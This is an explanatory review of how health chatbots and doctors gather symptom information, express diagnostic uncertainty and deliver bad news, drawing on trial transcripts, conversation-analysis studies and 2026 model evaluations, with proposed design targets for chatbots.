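In one of the twelve dialogues, a participant described abdominal pain that left them "curled up in pain" and asked the chatbot what it recommended. The chatbot replied that the pain and vomiting were "likely to be short-lived" and suggested rest, fluids, and seeing a doctor if the symptoms persisted. It had not asked how long they had already lasted. A doctor would normally find that out before offering reassurance, because whether reassurance is justified depends on the answer.

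The user then volunteered the missing details, saying that the pain had been going on for a few months and was not improving, and that they had vomited twice in the past week. The chatbot now called vomiting twice a week "a cause for concern", told the user to see a healthcare provider, and listed infections, acid reflux and stomach ulcers as possible causes.

The chatbot did not acknowledge that it had been reassuring one message earlier, so the user could not tell what had changed its assessment. Amelung and colleagues think this may have damaged the user's trust and sense of safety. The chatbot had also treated two episodes in one week as a regular pattern and overlooked the months of pain, which were arguably more important.

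The user then asked, "Do I need to be seen today?" The chatbot apologised for not finding any relevant information and asked whether it could help with anything else.

The participant reminded the chatbot that it had called the vomiting concerning, and repeated both questions. The chatbot again found nothing about urgency, then explained how doctors diagnose cyclic vomiting syndrome, which the participant had not asked about. The participant was trying to decide how soon to seek care, and still had no answer after four replies.

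The chatbot could have given a useful answer without diagnosing the pain. It could have told the user to get help the same day if the pain became constant or came with a fever, yellowing skin or blood in the vomit, and otherwise to see a GP within days because the pain had lasted for months.

Another participant's conversation had a more promising start. The user mentioned only a pain in the tummy, and the chatbot expressed sympathy, asked about food and stress, and suggested they work out the cause together. The user replied that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals. Gallstones, one of the conditions in the trial, often cause pain like this, but the chatbot suggested indigestion and recommended smaller meals and a walk after eating. When the user agreed to try that, the chatbot sent an empty reply, and the user had to ask whether to see a GP.

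The raters gave this dialogue a plus for sensitivity and praised the early question. But a friendly question does little good if the chatbot does not use the answer, which here should have led it to ask more about the pain.

In a third dialogue, the scenario involved a 26-year-old new mother who was exhausted and short of breath. The chatbot first suggested angina and heart attack. When the user added that she had nearly fainted and looked pale, it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar, without indicating which was most likely. Anaemia was among the conditions the trial covered, so a researcher counting relevant conditions would record a success, but the user had no reason to choose it over the others.

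### How far the results apply to newer models

The error rates describe the three models tested, which date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

One test suggests that choosing the right level of care can stay difficult as models improve. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) includes results for GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 on 112 replies each, spread evenly over four levels of urgency. Both models recognised all 28 emergencies, but GPT-4o chose the right level in 42.0% of cases overall and GPT-5 in 45.5%. On average, both advised more urgent care than necessary. The test covered psychiatric triage from a single message, so it doesn't show how either model would respond to a person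 who reveals symptoms gradually.

### A system built to ask questions

By October 2026, Microsoft had a system, MAI-DxO, that did very well at getting the information it needed, a task the Oxford chatbots had done badly. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and a paper in the journal *Science* describe it. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system first chooses questions about the patient's history and examination, then orders tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as it goes.

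One underlying model plays five doctors with different jobs. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the work.

Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with a short summary, and a second model held the rest of the file and released a finding only when MAI-DxO requested it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On a set of more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

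The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams would usually handle cases this hard. The five-role arrangement also explains only part of the improvement. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that much of it came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

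*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, retells one case from the paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own went through a series of tests for nerve disease and gave a vague explanation that missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to the patient's past gastric bypass and low fruit intake. It identified scurvy as a possible cause, and a vitamin C test confirmed it.

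### Medical knowledge and conversation with lay people

The difference between 83% and the Oxford figure of 34.5% doesn't measure how much accuracy drops when a chatbot talks to the public, because the two studies used different models, and one covered rare diseases while the other covered common ones. MAI-DxO also stated the diagnosis itself, while in Oxford the participant had to find an answer in the conversation and write it down.

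The comparison is still useful because it separates tasks that are often lumped together as "knowledge". A health chatbot has to interpret the facts, work out which ones are missing, get them from someone who may not understand the question, and leave that person able to act on the result. Microsoft's test covers interpreting the facts and choosing the questions, and the system did both better than the physicians. The weak structuring in the Oxford transcripts is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. The chatbots in that trial were general-purpose products, and they usually just answered. Amelung and colleagues also point to Google's AMIE, which communicated in a more patient-centred way than doctors in an earlier study.

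Microsoft's test used a case file in place of a lay person. A real patient may forget when a symptom began, hold something back out of embarrassment, or need a question explained. Someone with weak legs would probably not think to mention how much fruit they eat or an old operation, so a chatbot would have to ask about both in everyday words, and might get "I eat fine" in reply. The test also did not measure whether a patient would know how soon to seek care, which the participant with abdominal pain wanted to know.

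Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The study will show whether MAI-DxO can get the facts from real people. To find out what patients take away from the conversation, researchers would also have to ask them, as the Oxford team did.

### The target

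The target below addresses the failures in the transcripts. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

- Situation: a user describes a symptom and wants to know what it could be or what to do about it.
- Action: before it comments on how serious the problem is, the chatbot asks the few questions whose answers would change where the user should go, including how long the symptom has lasted. After these, and after asking about "something else", it recommends one level of care and how soon to seek it. It puts the most likely explanation first and separately names any dangerous one that a clinician needs to rule out. If new information changes the assessment, it states what changed and why. If the user asks how urgent the problem is, the first sentence of the reply answers.
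- Exceptions: if the first message describes an emergency, the chatbot directs the user to help at once. If the user can't or won't answer a question, it gives its best recommendation and explains which answer would alter it. A request for general information needs no history.
- Check: the developer gives members of the public written cases for which doctors have agreed on the right level of care, and assigns them at random to this chatbot, to one that answers straight away, or to their usual sources. Afterwards, participants state where they would go, how soon and why. The developer counts needless emergency visits as well as missed emergencies, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss nothing. Reviewers who don't know these results mark in each transcript whether the questions came before the assessment and whether every question about urgency got an answer.

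## How doctors and chatbots say they are unsure of a diagnosis

A confident tone, like the one that won over a participant in the Oxford trial, helps patients only if the advice is likely to be right. In primary care, doctors often can't be sure what is wrong. Most symptoms seen in primary care clear up within three months, and about a third may never be explained, according to research cited in *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022). Doctors have to tell patients what they think while allowing that they may be wrong.

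### Giving a verdict or showing the evidence

A doctor can simply state a diagnosis or also explain the evidence for it. Peräkylä (1998), in *Authority and accountability*, examined how doctors balance their authority to name the illness against their duty to show their evidence, using more than 100 video recordings of Finnish primary care visits. One doctor began, "As tapping on the vertebrae didn't cause any pain", and then told the patient what that suggested.

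Hearing the evidence for a diagnosis lets a patient correct that evidence, for instance by pointing out that the same tap hurt yesterday, rather than only accept or reject the diagnosis. In *Agency and Authority* (2002), Peräkylä found that how patients replied to a diagnosis was strongly associated with whether the doctor had mentioned evidence. Even patients who replied at length still treated the doctor as the final authority on medical reasoning.

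*The diagnostic moment* (Heritage and McArthur, 2019) examined 201 conditions that doctors treated during 255 filmed visits in the western United States. Doctors stated a diagnosis at the expected point in the visit for only 53% of the conditions. They hedged or otherwise cast doubt on 66% of those diagnoses, with phrases such as "it looks like" or "probably", and gave 30% of them without looking at the patient.

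Some of the missing diagnoses may have come earlier in the visit. Khazen, Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Anatomy of diagnosis in a clinical encounter*, analysed audio recordings of 28 urgent care visits with seven doctors around Boston. Seventeen of the visits had no separate diagnosis phase, but in 24 the doctor began suggesting diagnoses during the history or the examination. In ten visits the doctor sounded surer as the visit went on. One doctor told a patient with a swollen toe early on, "I think most likely this is not an infection, that it's gout". At the end the doctor returned to gout, explaining that the same toe had swollen months before and that only the toe was red and tender. That patient could follow why the doctor had become surer, unlike the Oxford participant whose chatbot went from reassurance to concern without explanation.

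### Doubt gets patients talking

Patients said little or nothing after 59% of the diagnoses in the American recordings that Heritage and McArthur studied. The sociologist Christian Heath had noticed the same quiet in British general practice. According to Barnes and Woods, he found that patients spoke up when something encouraged them to, such as a doctor who sounded unsure or a diagnosis that conflicted with what they had suggested. One doctor began a diagnosis with the tentative question "If I was to say to you…?", and this kind of opening drew out patients' own views. Patients in the American recordings also replied at greater length when the doctor hedged.

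Disagreeing with a diagnosis takes more effort when the doctor states it confidently. Silence doesn't register as an objection, so the patient has to ask something that questions the doctor's work, such as "Did you check her throat?" (an example from Stivers and Tate). When the doctor has already expressed doubt, the patient can add information without challenging anyone.

That information can also mislead. Stivers and Tate describe visits in which clinicians explained that a genetic test had found a variant of unknown importance in a child. When a parent then mentioned having symptoms that seemed to fit, the clinician could shift towards treating the variant as the cause, although the parent's symptoms might have been a coincidence.

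A chatbot has good reason to show its evidence, since it depends almost entirely on what the user has typed. If it writes that a strained muscle is likely "because the pain started after you lifted something", the user can reply that the pain started the night before.

### What a normal result leaves unexplained

A doctor who rules out a heart attack has good news, but the patient's chest may still hurt. Douglas Maynard and Richard Frankel call the leftover complaint the "symptom residue". In the recordings they analysed, patients who were told they didn't have a serious disease tried to justify their visit, because their symptoms hadn't gone away. Patients can hear "Everything's normal" as a judgement that they had nothing to complain about.

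Their paper is based on very few cases, so it identifies the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, give some idea of how doctors handle it. They recruited 36 doctors from five British hospitals, gave each the same four written cases and asked them to tell an interviewer exactly what they would tell a typical patient.

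| Case | What remained uncertain | What the doctors said |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain in a fit man of 45, all tests normal | The cause, with a small chance of angina | 36% acknowledged that they couldn't explain the pain; 36% suggested a harmless cause, such as a muscle |
| Sudden headache in a man of 30, brain scan normal | The cause, with a very small chance of a missed bleed | 25% acknowledged that they couldn't explain it; one doctor said outright that the scan could miss a bleed |
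| Three years of bowel trouble, tests normal | Whether irritable bowel syndrome was the right diagnosis | 47% mentioned no other condition; one doctor said the diagnosis might be wrong |
| Mild anaemia in a woman of 75, further tests planned | Almost everything, including whether she had a blood cancer | 83% named a harmless cause; 42% mentioned cancer |

The doctors had identical information, so differences between the cases can't explain why some spoke of cancer and others didn't. Their reasons often conflicted. Many avoided naming unlikely diseases so as not to frighten patients, while a few named them because patients might already be worried about them and want to know the doctor had considered them. One doctor saw no point in mentioning that a scan can miss things: "You need to be confident, and that confidence goes on to your patients." Another named cancer so that patients would follow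 up if a test result got lost. Most had received no formal teaching on the subject.

These were statements to an interviewer, with no patient there to look worried or ask a question. Khazen and colleagues, who recorded real visits, concluded that doctors frequently acknowledge uncertainty. But they classed "I think" as uncertain and "probably" as certain, whereas Heritage and McArthur counted "probably" as a hedge. Cox and colleagues also found hedges in about half of the doctors' explanations, but rarely a plain admission that the diagnosis might be wrong. The studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. They show that doctors often soften a diagnosis but seldom tell patients what they don't know.

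### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Dahm and colleagues searched for every study of how primary care doctors tell patients about diagnostic uncertainty. They screened more than 1,200 papers and included 19. Doctors in these studies admitted doubt openly ("I don't know"), implied it ("this could be…") or kept it to themselves.

Some studies suggest that openly admitting uncertainty damages trust. In an American experiment, 71 parents read about a doctor dealing with abdominal pain that had lasted three weeks. Parents found the doctor less trustworthy and less competent when the doctor was "not sure" than when the doctor gave a "most likely" cause or a short list of possible ones. In a British survey of 550 patients, "I don't know" lowered confidence in the GP, and patients minded it more than GPs expected, though they did not mind a GP looking something up.

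American researchers, however, found no link between admitting uncertainty and lower trust when they compared recordings of 100 doctors with ratings from their patients. In a clinic for American veterans, patients were more satisfied when the doctor expressed uncertainty, but only if the doctor also gave plenty of information and treated them as partners. That study covered 43 visits, all with men.

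A Swiss study found that expressing doubt lowered satisfaction only when a woman doctor did so to a male patient. If the effect depends on who is speaking, results from doctors are a poor guide to how users would react to an unsure chatbot. Doctors most need a comparison with hiding doubt, but none of the studies in the review measured what patients thought of a doctor who had done so, for example after the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

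The safest reading is that both the wording and what accompanies it matter. "Most likely a virus, less likely a bacterial infection" tells the patient more than "I'm not sure", and in the one experiment it also reduced trust less. Developers should not aim for the highest possible trust, because users ought to trust a chatbot's answer less when it is based on little information.

### Safety-netting step by step

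Doctors who can't be certain usually use safety-netting, which means telling the patient what to watch for, and when and where to seek help, in case the assessment is wrong. For the man with the headache and the normal scan, full safety-netting could have five steps.

1. The doctor gives the assessment and how firm it is. A bleed is very unlikely, but the cause of the headache is unknown.
2. The doctor describes what should happen next. The pain should keep easing over the next day or two.
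3. The doctor names the changes that matter, such as another sudden severe headache, a stiff neck, weakness or confusion.
4. The doctor tells him where to go and how fast, which here means an emergency department, at once.
5. The doctor explains why. The scan is very good at finding a bleed but could have missed a small one.

Doctors often tell patients when to come back without explaining why. In the headache case in the study by Cox and colleagues, 77% of the doctors told the patient to return if the symptoms got worse or didn't clear up, without mentioning that they might have missed something. Only one doctor gave that reason. In the bowel case, doctors told the patient to return if he lost weight or saw blood, and again only one explained that these could be signs of cancer.

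A patient who knows the reason can judge a change that wasn't on the list, and may feel less foolish about going back. Step 5 is therefore a reasonable precaution, but Cox and colleagues note that there is little evidence that admitting uncertainty in this way reduces diagnostic errors.

A chatbot has to adapt the fourth step more than the others. A hospital doctor can tell the patient to "come back to us", but a chatbot has no clinic, so it has to name a service that exists where the user lives. But its advice is in writing, so someone who wakes at three in the morning with a worse headache can read the list again.

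### Do a model's words match the odds?

A patient who reads "unlikely" needs the word to mean roughly the same thing each time. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine language models use such words consistently. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a patient having cancer or a region flooding. The model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

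Likelihood and certainty are different. Two patients can both have a 10% chance of a disease, but the estimates might range from 9% to 11% for one and from 2% to 20% for the other. The second patient has more to gain from another test.

The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether their phrases got stronger as the numbers rose, and took off points for phrases a model never used. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. Its phrases were also close to the meanings experts give them, with an average error of about 8 percentage points, and it always chose the same phrase for the same numbers. For certainty it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. Nearly all of them defaulted to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the spread of the estimates.

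The low scores for certainty partly reflect the design of the test. For a chance near 50%, even the least certain set of estimates mostly stayed within about 14 percentage points either side. Calling that "completely uncertain" would have been wrong, yet models lost points for never using the phrase. When the researchers scored certainty by the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

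### Confidence when information is missing

A chatbot that is told about someone's chest pain has to judge for itself how much it knows, because it has no list of estimates to translate. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had them state their confidence in each answer. The researchers then added warnings to the questions. The strongest warning was that the information might not be enough to make a diagnosis with certainty.

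The warnings barely changed the models' average confidence, which went from 81% to 80% for GPT-5 and from 91% to 90% for the older GPT-4o. The warnings removed no facts, and the models got about as many questions right as before, so in that sense they were correct to keep their confidence steady. The researchers, however, read this as a failure to take uncertainty into account. It is more worrying that some models were overconfident even before the warnings. GPT-4o was 91% confident but right 78% of the time, and the small open model Mistral 7B was 99% confident but right half the time. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time, so its confidence was about where it should be.

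In a second test, the researchers replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. But GPT-5 was also less often badly overconfident. Its average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

This test doesn't quite reproduce a patient leaving something out, either, because the question still contained all its facts and was missing only the correct answer option. A closer test would delete a decisive detail from a case, such as how long the pain has lasted, and check whether the chatbot becomes less sure or asks for that detail. Both 2026 tests also used fixed answer formats, while a chatbot writes in sentences and can explain what information it is missing.

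### Rewriting a report can remove its doubt

People also ask chatbots to put scan reports or hospital letters into plain language. The doctor has already decided how much doubt to express, and the chatbot only has to keep it. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents. They had marked 9,184 findings in these documents, along with words such as "possible", "likely" or "no evidence of".

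When the models rewrote the documents for patients, they dropped more than half of the marked findings. Among the findings they kept, they preserved the original degree of certainty in only 34% to 39%. More than two in five were stated as certain, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". The models added doubt absent from the original in about 2% of cases or fewer.

Explicitly telling the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the share that kept the right degree of certainty to 43–48%. The models did better when summarising for clinicians, where the same instruction raised the share to 56–63%. Yet when asked directly about uncertainty, one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 78% of sample phrases correctly. The models seem to have less trouble understanding "possible" than keeping it when they simplify a text.

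The figures are less precise than they look. A rule-based program marked the findings, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample of its work correct. The document had firmly ruled out about a third of the findings, so the results include cases where the simplified version lost a negative as well as cases where it lost doubt. All three models were also smaller or cheaper ones. Still, the errors were overwhelmingly towards certainty, and a patient who reads only the simplified version cannot notice them.

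### A five-step scale for expressed doubt

Developers who want a chatbot to express doubt well need a way to tell useful doubt from a routine disclaimer. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) offer a scale from 1 to 5 in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*.

| Score | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sounds certain although the case is ambiguous |
| 2 | Hedges in general terms, such as "please consult a doctor", without dealing with what is uncertain in this case |
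| 3 | Acknowledges the uncertainty and names its source, such as a missing chest X-ray |
| 4 | Matches its confidence to the evidence and separates what is known from what is uncertain or missing |
| 5 | Also sorts conclusions into established, probable, possible and unresolved, and gives a sensible next step or explains why the question can't be settled yet |

A blanket disclaimer scores only one point more than false certainty. It may protect the company that runs the chatbot, but it applies equally to a heart attack and a bruise, so it doesn't help patients tell a serious problem from a minor one.

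Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters agree on an answer's score, or whether higher scores go with better decisions. The scale also covers only one answer at a time, so it can't show whether a chatbot's "probably" is right as often as it should be. To check that, a developer has to compare many answers with what the patients turned out to have.

### Chest pain after moving house

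A hypothetical 29-year-old woman writes to a chatbot that the left side of her chest has been sore since she carried boxes upstairs two days ago. It hurts when she twists or presses on the spot. When asked, she reports no breathlessness, fever, faintness or leg swelling, no pain on exertion, and no history of heart trouble or blood clots. The most likely explanation is a strained muscle, though nobody has examined her.

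One possible reply is a blanket disclaimer: "Chest pain can have many causes, some of them serious. I'm not a doctor, so please consult a healthcare professional." This scores 2. It is true, but it ignores what the patient has just described and doesn't tell her whether to call an ambulance or book an appointment for next week. She has also read the same disclaimer under other health answers.

A second reply is falsely certain: "You've pulled a muscle. It's nothing to do with your heart." This scores 1, even though the diagnosis is probably right. If the pain becomes tight and heavy that evening, the reply gives her a reason to ignore it. She also can't see that the diagnosis depends on the boxes, so she won't think to mention that the soreness began before the move.

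A third reply gives the reason for the doubt: "This is probably a strained muscle, because it started after lifting and hurts when you press on it. I can't examine you or check your heart, so I can't rule out a heart or lung problem, although nothing you've described points to one. A GP can do both, so try to see one in the next few days. If the pain becomes heavy or spreads to your arm or jaw, or you feel breathless, sweaty or faint, call an ambulance straight away, because those can be signs of a heart or lung problem."

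That reply would score 5. It is the longest of the three, but every sentence is about her. It gives the probable cause, the evidence for it, what remains unknown, who can find out, and what should make her change her plans.

Suppose she sees the GP, has a normal heart tracing and comes back to the chatbot because her chest is still sore. A reply that only congratulated her on the result would not address the symptom residue, the soreness that remains after the good news. The chatbot should tell her what the tracing makes less likely, acknowledge that it doesn't explain the pain, and say how long a strained muscle should take to heal and what to do if it still hurts after that.

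### The target

The target below combines what doctors do well in the recordings with the steps they often leave out. It covers doubt about what is wrong now, not how an illness will turn out.

- Situation: the chatbot suggests what may be causing a symptom, explains a test result to someone who still has symptoms, or puts a medical document into plain language.
- Action: it gives the most likely explanation with a word that fits the odds, and the facts from the user that support it. It names the particular thing it doesn't know and what could settle it. It then tells the user what to watch for, how soon to act, where to go and why. After a normal result, it acknowledges any symptom that the result leaves unexplained. When it rewrites a document, "possible" stays "possible".
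- Exceptions: in an emergency the chatbot sends the user to help first, and doubt about the exact cause must not weaken that advice. Well-established facts need no hedge. If the user wants a short answer, the chatbot can cut the explanation but keeps the warning signs.
- Check: two reviewers score each answer on the five-step scale without seeing each other's scores, and the developer measures how often they agree. The developer also deletes a decisive fact from a set of cases and checks that the chatbot becomes less sure or asks for it. For documents, reviewers compare every "possible" and "likely" with the rewritten version. Finally, members of the public read either this kind of answer or one with a general disclaimer, with chance deciding which, and then state what is still uncertain and what would make them seek help.

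## Giving bad news in the clinic and through a chatbot

In a 1961 survey of American physicians, 90% said they would not tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. In a similar survey in 1979, 97% said they would. The sociologist Douglas Maynard cites both figures in *How to tell patients bad news* (1997) and adds that doctors get little training in how to give such news. In these cases, unlike those in the previous section, the doctor may have little doubt about the diagnosis, and the hard part is telling the patient.

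### Warning, bluntness and stalling

Maynard, who by 1997 had studied the delivery of news for more than ten years, describes three ways doctors give bad news. Some are blunt and state the diagnosis as soon as they walk in. Others stall, starting to tell the truth but retreating into euphemism or false reassurance when the patient looks upset. Maynard recommends the third, forecasting, in which the doctor warns the patient that bad news is coming, waits for a sign that the patient is ready, and then gives the news. The warning can be a sentence such as "I am sorry, but I have some bad news", or just a serious face and a closed office door.

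Maynard (2017), in *Delivering bad news in emergency care medicine*, explains why forecasting seems to work better. The warning lets people start working out the news for themselves, so the doctor confirms something they have already begun to grasp. When the doctor gives the news abruptly or keeps people in suspense, they have to take it in alone and are more likely to deny it, blame someone or treat it as a joke.

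A mother called Tammy describes a blunt doctor in *What does this mean for our future?*, an interview study of women whose children have Down syndrome. She was watching television in hospital after giving birth when a paediatrician came in without her baby, gave his name and told her they thought the baby had Down syndrome. He did not suggest waking her husband first. When she started crying, he kept talking and began to explain what DNA is, which she already knew.

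A warning would have given Tammy a moment to prepare, and the doctor could have learned what she already understood by asking her. But she had suspected nothing, so the news would probably have shocked her however he gave it. Maynard bases his case for forecasting on comparisons of how people responded in different situations, not on a trial that assigned doctors to different approaches.

### Asking what the patient already thinks

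A doctor can also forecast the news by asking what the patient or parent already thinks, then building the news on the answer. Maynard calls this a perspective-display sequence. He recorded many of them in clinics where doctors told parents the results of a child's developmental assessment. Here is one example.

1. The doctor asks for the parent's view. Here the doctor asks a mother what she sees as her son's difficulty.
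2. The parent gives it. The mother answers that he doesn't understand everything, and that his own speech is hard to follow.
3. The doctor presents the news as agreement with that view and then adds to it. The doctor tells her that the clinic basically agrees, and that her son's main problem is with language.

People do something similar in everyday talk when they ask what a friend thought of a film before admitting they hated it. In the clinic, the parent's answer shows the doctor which words the parent uses and how far their view is from the findings. The mother also has less reason to reject the diagnosis, because part of it came from her.

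Saying "we agree with you" could hide a difference between what the doctor and the parent believe. A mother who has noticed that her son speaks unclearly may not have accepted that he has a lasting disability. The sequence also gives the doctor little to build on when someone suspects nothing, as with Tammy. *Communicating with patients and families about illness progression and end of life* (Ekberg, Parry and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 studies of recorded conversations and found that clinicians who asked first went on to use the answer, even when they saw things differently.

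Karen Lutfey and Maynard studied the same sequence in cancer care in 1998. According to Stivers and Tate's summary, the doctor asked terminally ill patients how they saw their own health and helped them put the bad news into words before giving a clinical view. Doctor and patient could talk about dying without using the word. The sequence is more demanding here than in the developmental clinic, because patients may have to be the first to hint at their own death. Stivers and Tate consider it an effective way to ease patients into accepting a prognosis, but recordings show only how patients responded during the consultation.

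### How hospice doctors open the subject of dying

Hospice patients know they have a terminal illness, but they may not want to discuss dying on a particular day. Raising the subject can cause distress, but waiting may leave the patient no time to plan. Pino, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Engaging Terminally Ill Patients in End of Life Talk*, studied how experienced doctors at an English hospice handled this. Of 37 recorded consultations, 14 included talk about dying, and three doctors conducted those 14.

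Most often (48 times), the doctors invited patients or their companions to say more about something they had already mentioned. In one case, a man with cancer had come with his brother, who described how the man panicked when he was in pain. The doctor asked the man what went through his mind at those times, and he said it was just a cough. The doctor then asked what he thought was going to happen, and the man said he thinks "this is it now".

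The table shows ways of raising the subject, roughly from least to most direct. The example of speaking about people in general comes from the review by Ekberg and colleagues, and the others come from the hospice study.

| What the clinician does | Example | How the patient can avoid the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Asks an open question about a problem the patient has mentioned | "What's going through your mind at that time?" | By talking about symptoms |
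| Returns to an earlier remark | "You mentioned about a feeling of throwing in the towel" | By giving the remark another meaning |
| Speaks about people in general | "sometimes when people are really unwell" | By not applying it to themselves |
| Describes a hypothetical situation | "do you ever wonder what will happen if they don't have treatment that works?" | By expecting the treatment to work |
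| Suggests the worry | "Do you worry about what's coming?" | Only by saying no |

The man who had talked of throwing in the towel explained that he meant stopping his pills, and the doctor accepted that. The doctors asked more direct questions only later in a consultation, after patients had passed up several chances to bring up dying themselves. Even then, the doctors left it to the patient to use the word first.

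Hypothetical questions help when a patient's plans depend on an unlikely recovery. Stivers and Tate describe a study of the same hospice recordings in which doctors used such questions to add another possible future to the patient's plans without saying those plans were wrong.

These methods don't always leave the choice with the patient. A man with a gastrointestinal tumour was worried about back pain, and his doctor kept asking about his thoughts in different ways until he had to say that he tried to shut his mind off the disease and didn't want to talk about it. The doctor then stopped asking. Pino and colleagues analysed only consultations in which doctor and patient discussed dying, so they can't say how often such questions don't lead to that discussion.

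### How patients ask how long they have

Patients at the hospice tended to ask about life expectancy with a statement rather than the question "How long do I have?" A patient might say, for example, that nobody can give a date but things seem to be going faster than in the spring. Stivers and Tate explain that patients can use such a statement to summarise what they already know, show that they are willing to hear more, and allow for the doctor not having an exact answer. Before giving an estimate, the doctors asked what patients already knew and whether they felt ready to hear it.

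*Communication about Prognosis during Patient-Initiated Second Opinion Consultations in Advanced Cancer Care* describes other patients, who often said openly that they wanted a prognosis but still asked cautiously. One woman started to say "life expectancy", stopped mid-word, and then asked how long she had left to live. Patients who seek a second opinion may have come for that answer, whereas a hospice patient may be there for pain relief.

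Some people don't want an estimate of how long they might live. In *Older adults' beliefs about physician-estimated life expectancy*, 34% of those surveyed did not want their main doctor to discuss this with them. Of the 75 people who did, 43 did not believe that their doctor could estimate it correctly. Most of the patients in *Patients’ preferences for delivering bad news in palliative care in Ethiopia* objected to hearing a prognosis and preferred the doctor to tell a family member. One patient had been told by a doctor that they had a month to live, and had outlived that prediction.

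A clinician has to find out what a patient wants to know before giving a numerical prognosis. For *Discussing prognosis and the end of life with patients with advanced cancer*, Owusuaa, van Lent and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 patients with advanced cancer or chronic lung disease. The patients wanted the doctor to raise the subject, but wanted to decide whether to continue and what to cover.

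### When treatment takes over the conversation

Oncologists often don't discuss prognosis with their patients. *Actual and Missed Opportunities for End-of-Life Care Discussions With Oncology Patients* found that only 21 of 423 outpatient visits (5%) included any discussion of end-of-life care. In a random sample of 93 visits, 35 contained a missed opportunity, for example when a patient voiced a fear of dying and the oncologist replied optimistically about the future.

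Talk about treatment can have the same effect. Stivers and Tate report on two studies of visits by people with end-stage lung cancer. After giving scan results that showed the disease was terminal, doctors listed what the treatments so far had achieved. That led easily into discussing the next treatment, and doctors and patients passed over what the scan meant for how long the patient might live.

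Ermers, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Communication patterns in decision-making consultations between patients with advanced cancer*, observed similar habits in 16 Dutch consultations recorded in 2019. Oncologists softened bad news with mild words, buried it in technical detail or changed the subject soon afterwards. When one patient asked, "Will I make it to my birthday?", the oncologist replied, "Yeah, I think so." A relative said that how it happens also matters. The oncologist said it would be strange if the patient didn't make it, and the conversation then moved to the scan results.

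Another oncologist talked about an ultrasound of "tiny glands" and tests for a virus, then said the structure of the lymph nodes looked disrupted. The oncologist began to say what this could very well be, and the patient finished the sentence with "cancer." The oncologist continued, "malignant cells again." This looks only a little like forecasting. The patient worked out the news and the doctor confirmed it, but the hints were technical findings, with no warning that they were leading to bad news. The doctor also replaced the patient's plain word with a vaguer one.

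The study is small, and scans clearly showed the cancer growing in only five of the 16 consultations. The researchers were mostly GPs and palliative care doctors, who acknowledge that their background influenced what they noticed. They also heard only one visit per patient, so they don't know what doctor and patient had discussed before.

Patients showed little sign of unhappiness. All 16 rated the conversation at 85 or more out of 100. One woman, who wept as the oncologist explained that immunotherapy was unlikely to help her, rated the conversation 90 and her involvement in the decision 5.

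Doctors have understandable reasons for softening bad news. *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* cites research showing that people generally prefer to give good news, doctors fear taking away hope, and patients tend to blame the doctor who delivers bad news. Mild language is not always a mistake. The hospice doctors also avoided the word "dying", but they came back to what a patient had hinted at, whereas the Dutch oncologists often moved on.

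### The teaching protocol and the recordings

Many doctors learn to break bad news from a protocol called SPIKES. LITFL's teaching page *Breaking Bad News to Patients and Relatives* traces it to a 2000 article by Baile and colleagues about patients with cancer. *Delivering Bad or Life-Altering News* lists the six steps the letters stand for: setting, perception, invitation, knowledge, emotion, and strategy and summary. The doctor finds a private place, asks what the patient understands, asks how much they want to know, gives the facts, responds to their feelings and agrees on a plan.

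The review by Ekberg and colleagues identified ten practices in recordings and turned them into five recommendations:

- Find out what the patient or relative thinks before giving your own view.
- Use the patient's own way of talking about the future, unless it hides what is likely to happen.
- Create chances to discuss the future, for example with a hypothetical question.
- Be clear about what is uncertain, such as how fast the illness will progress.
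- Show sensitivity, and mention positives, but not too soon.

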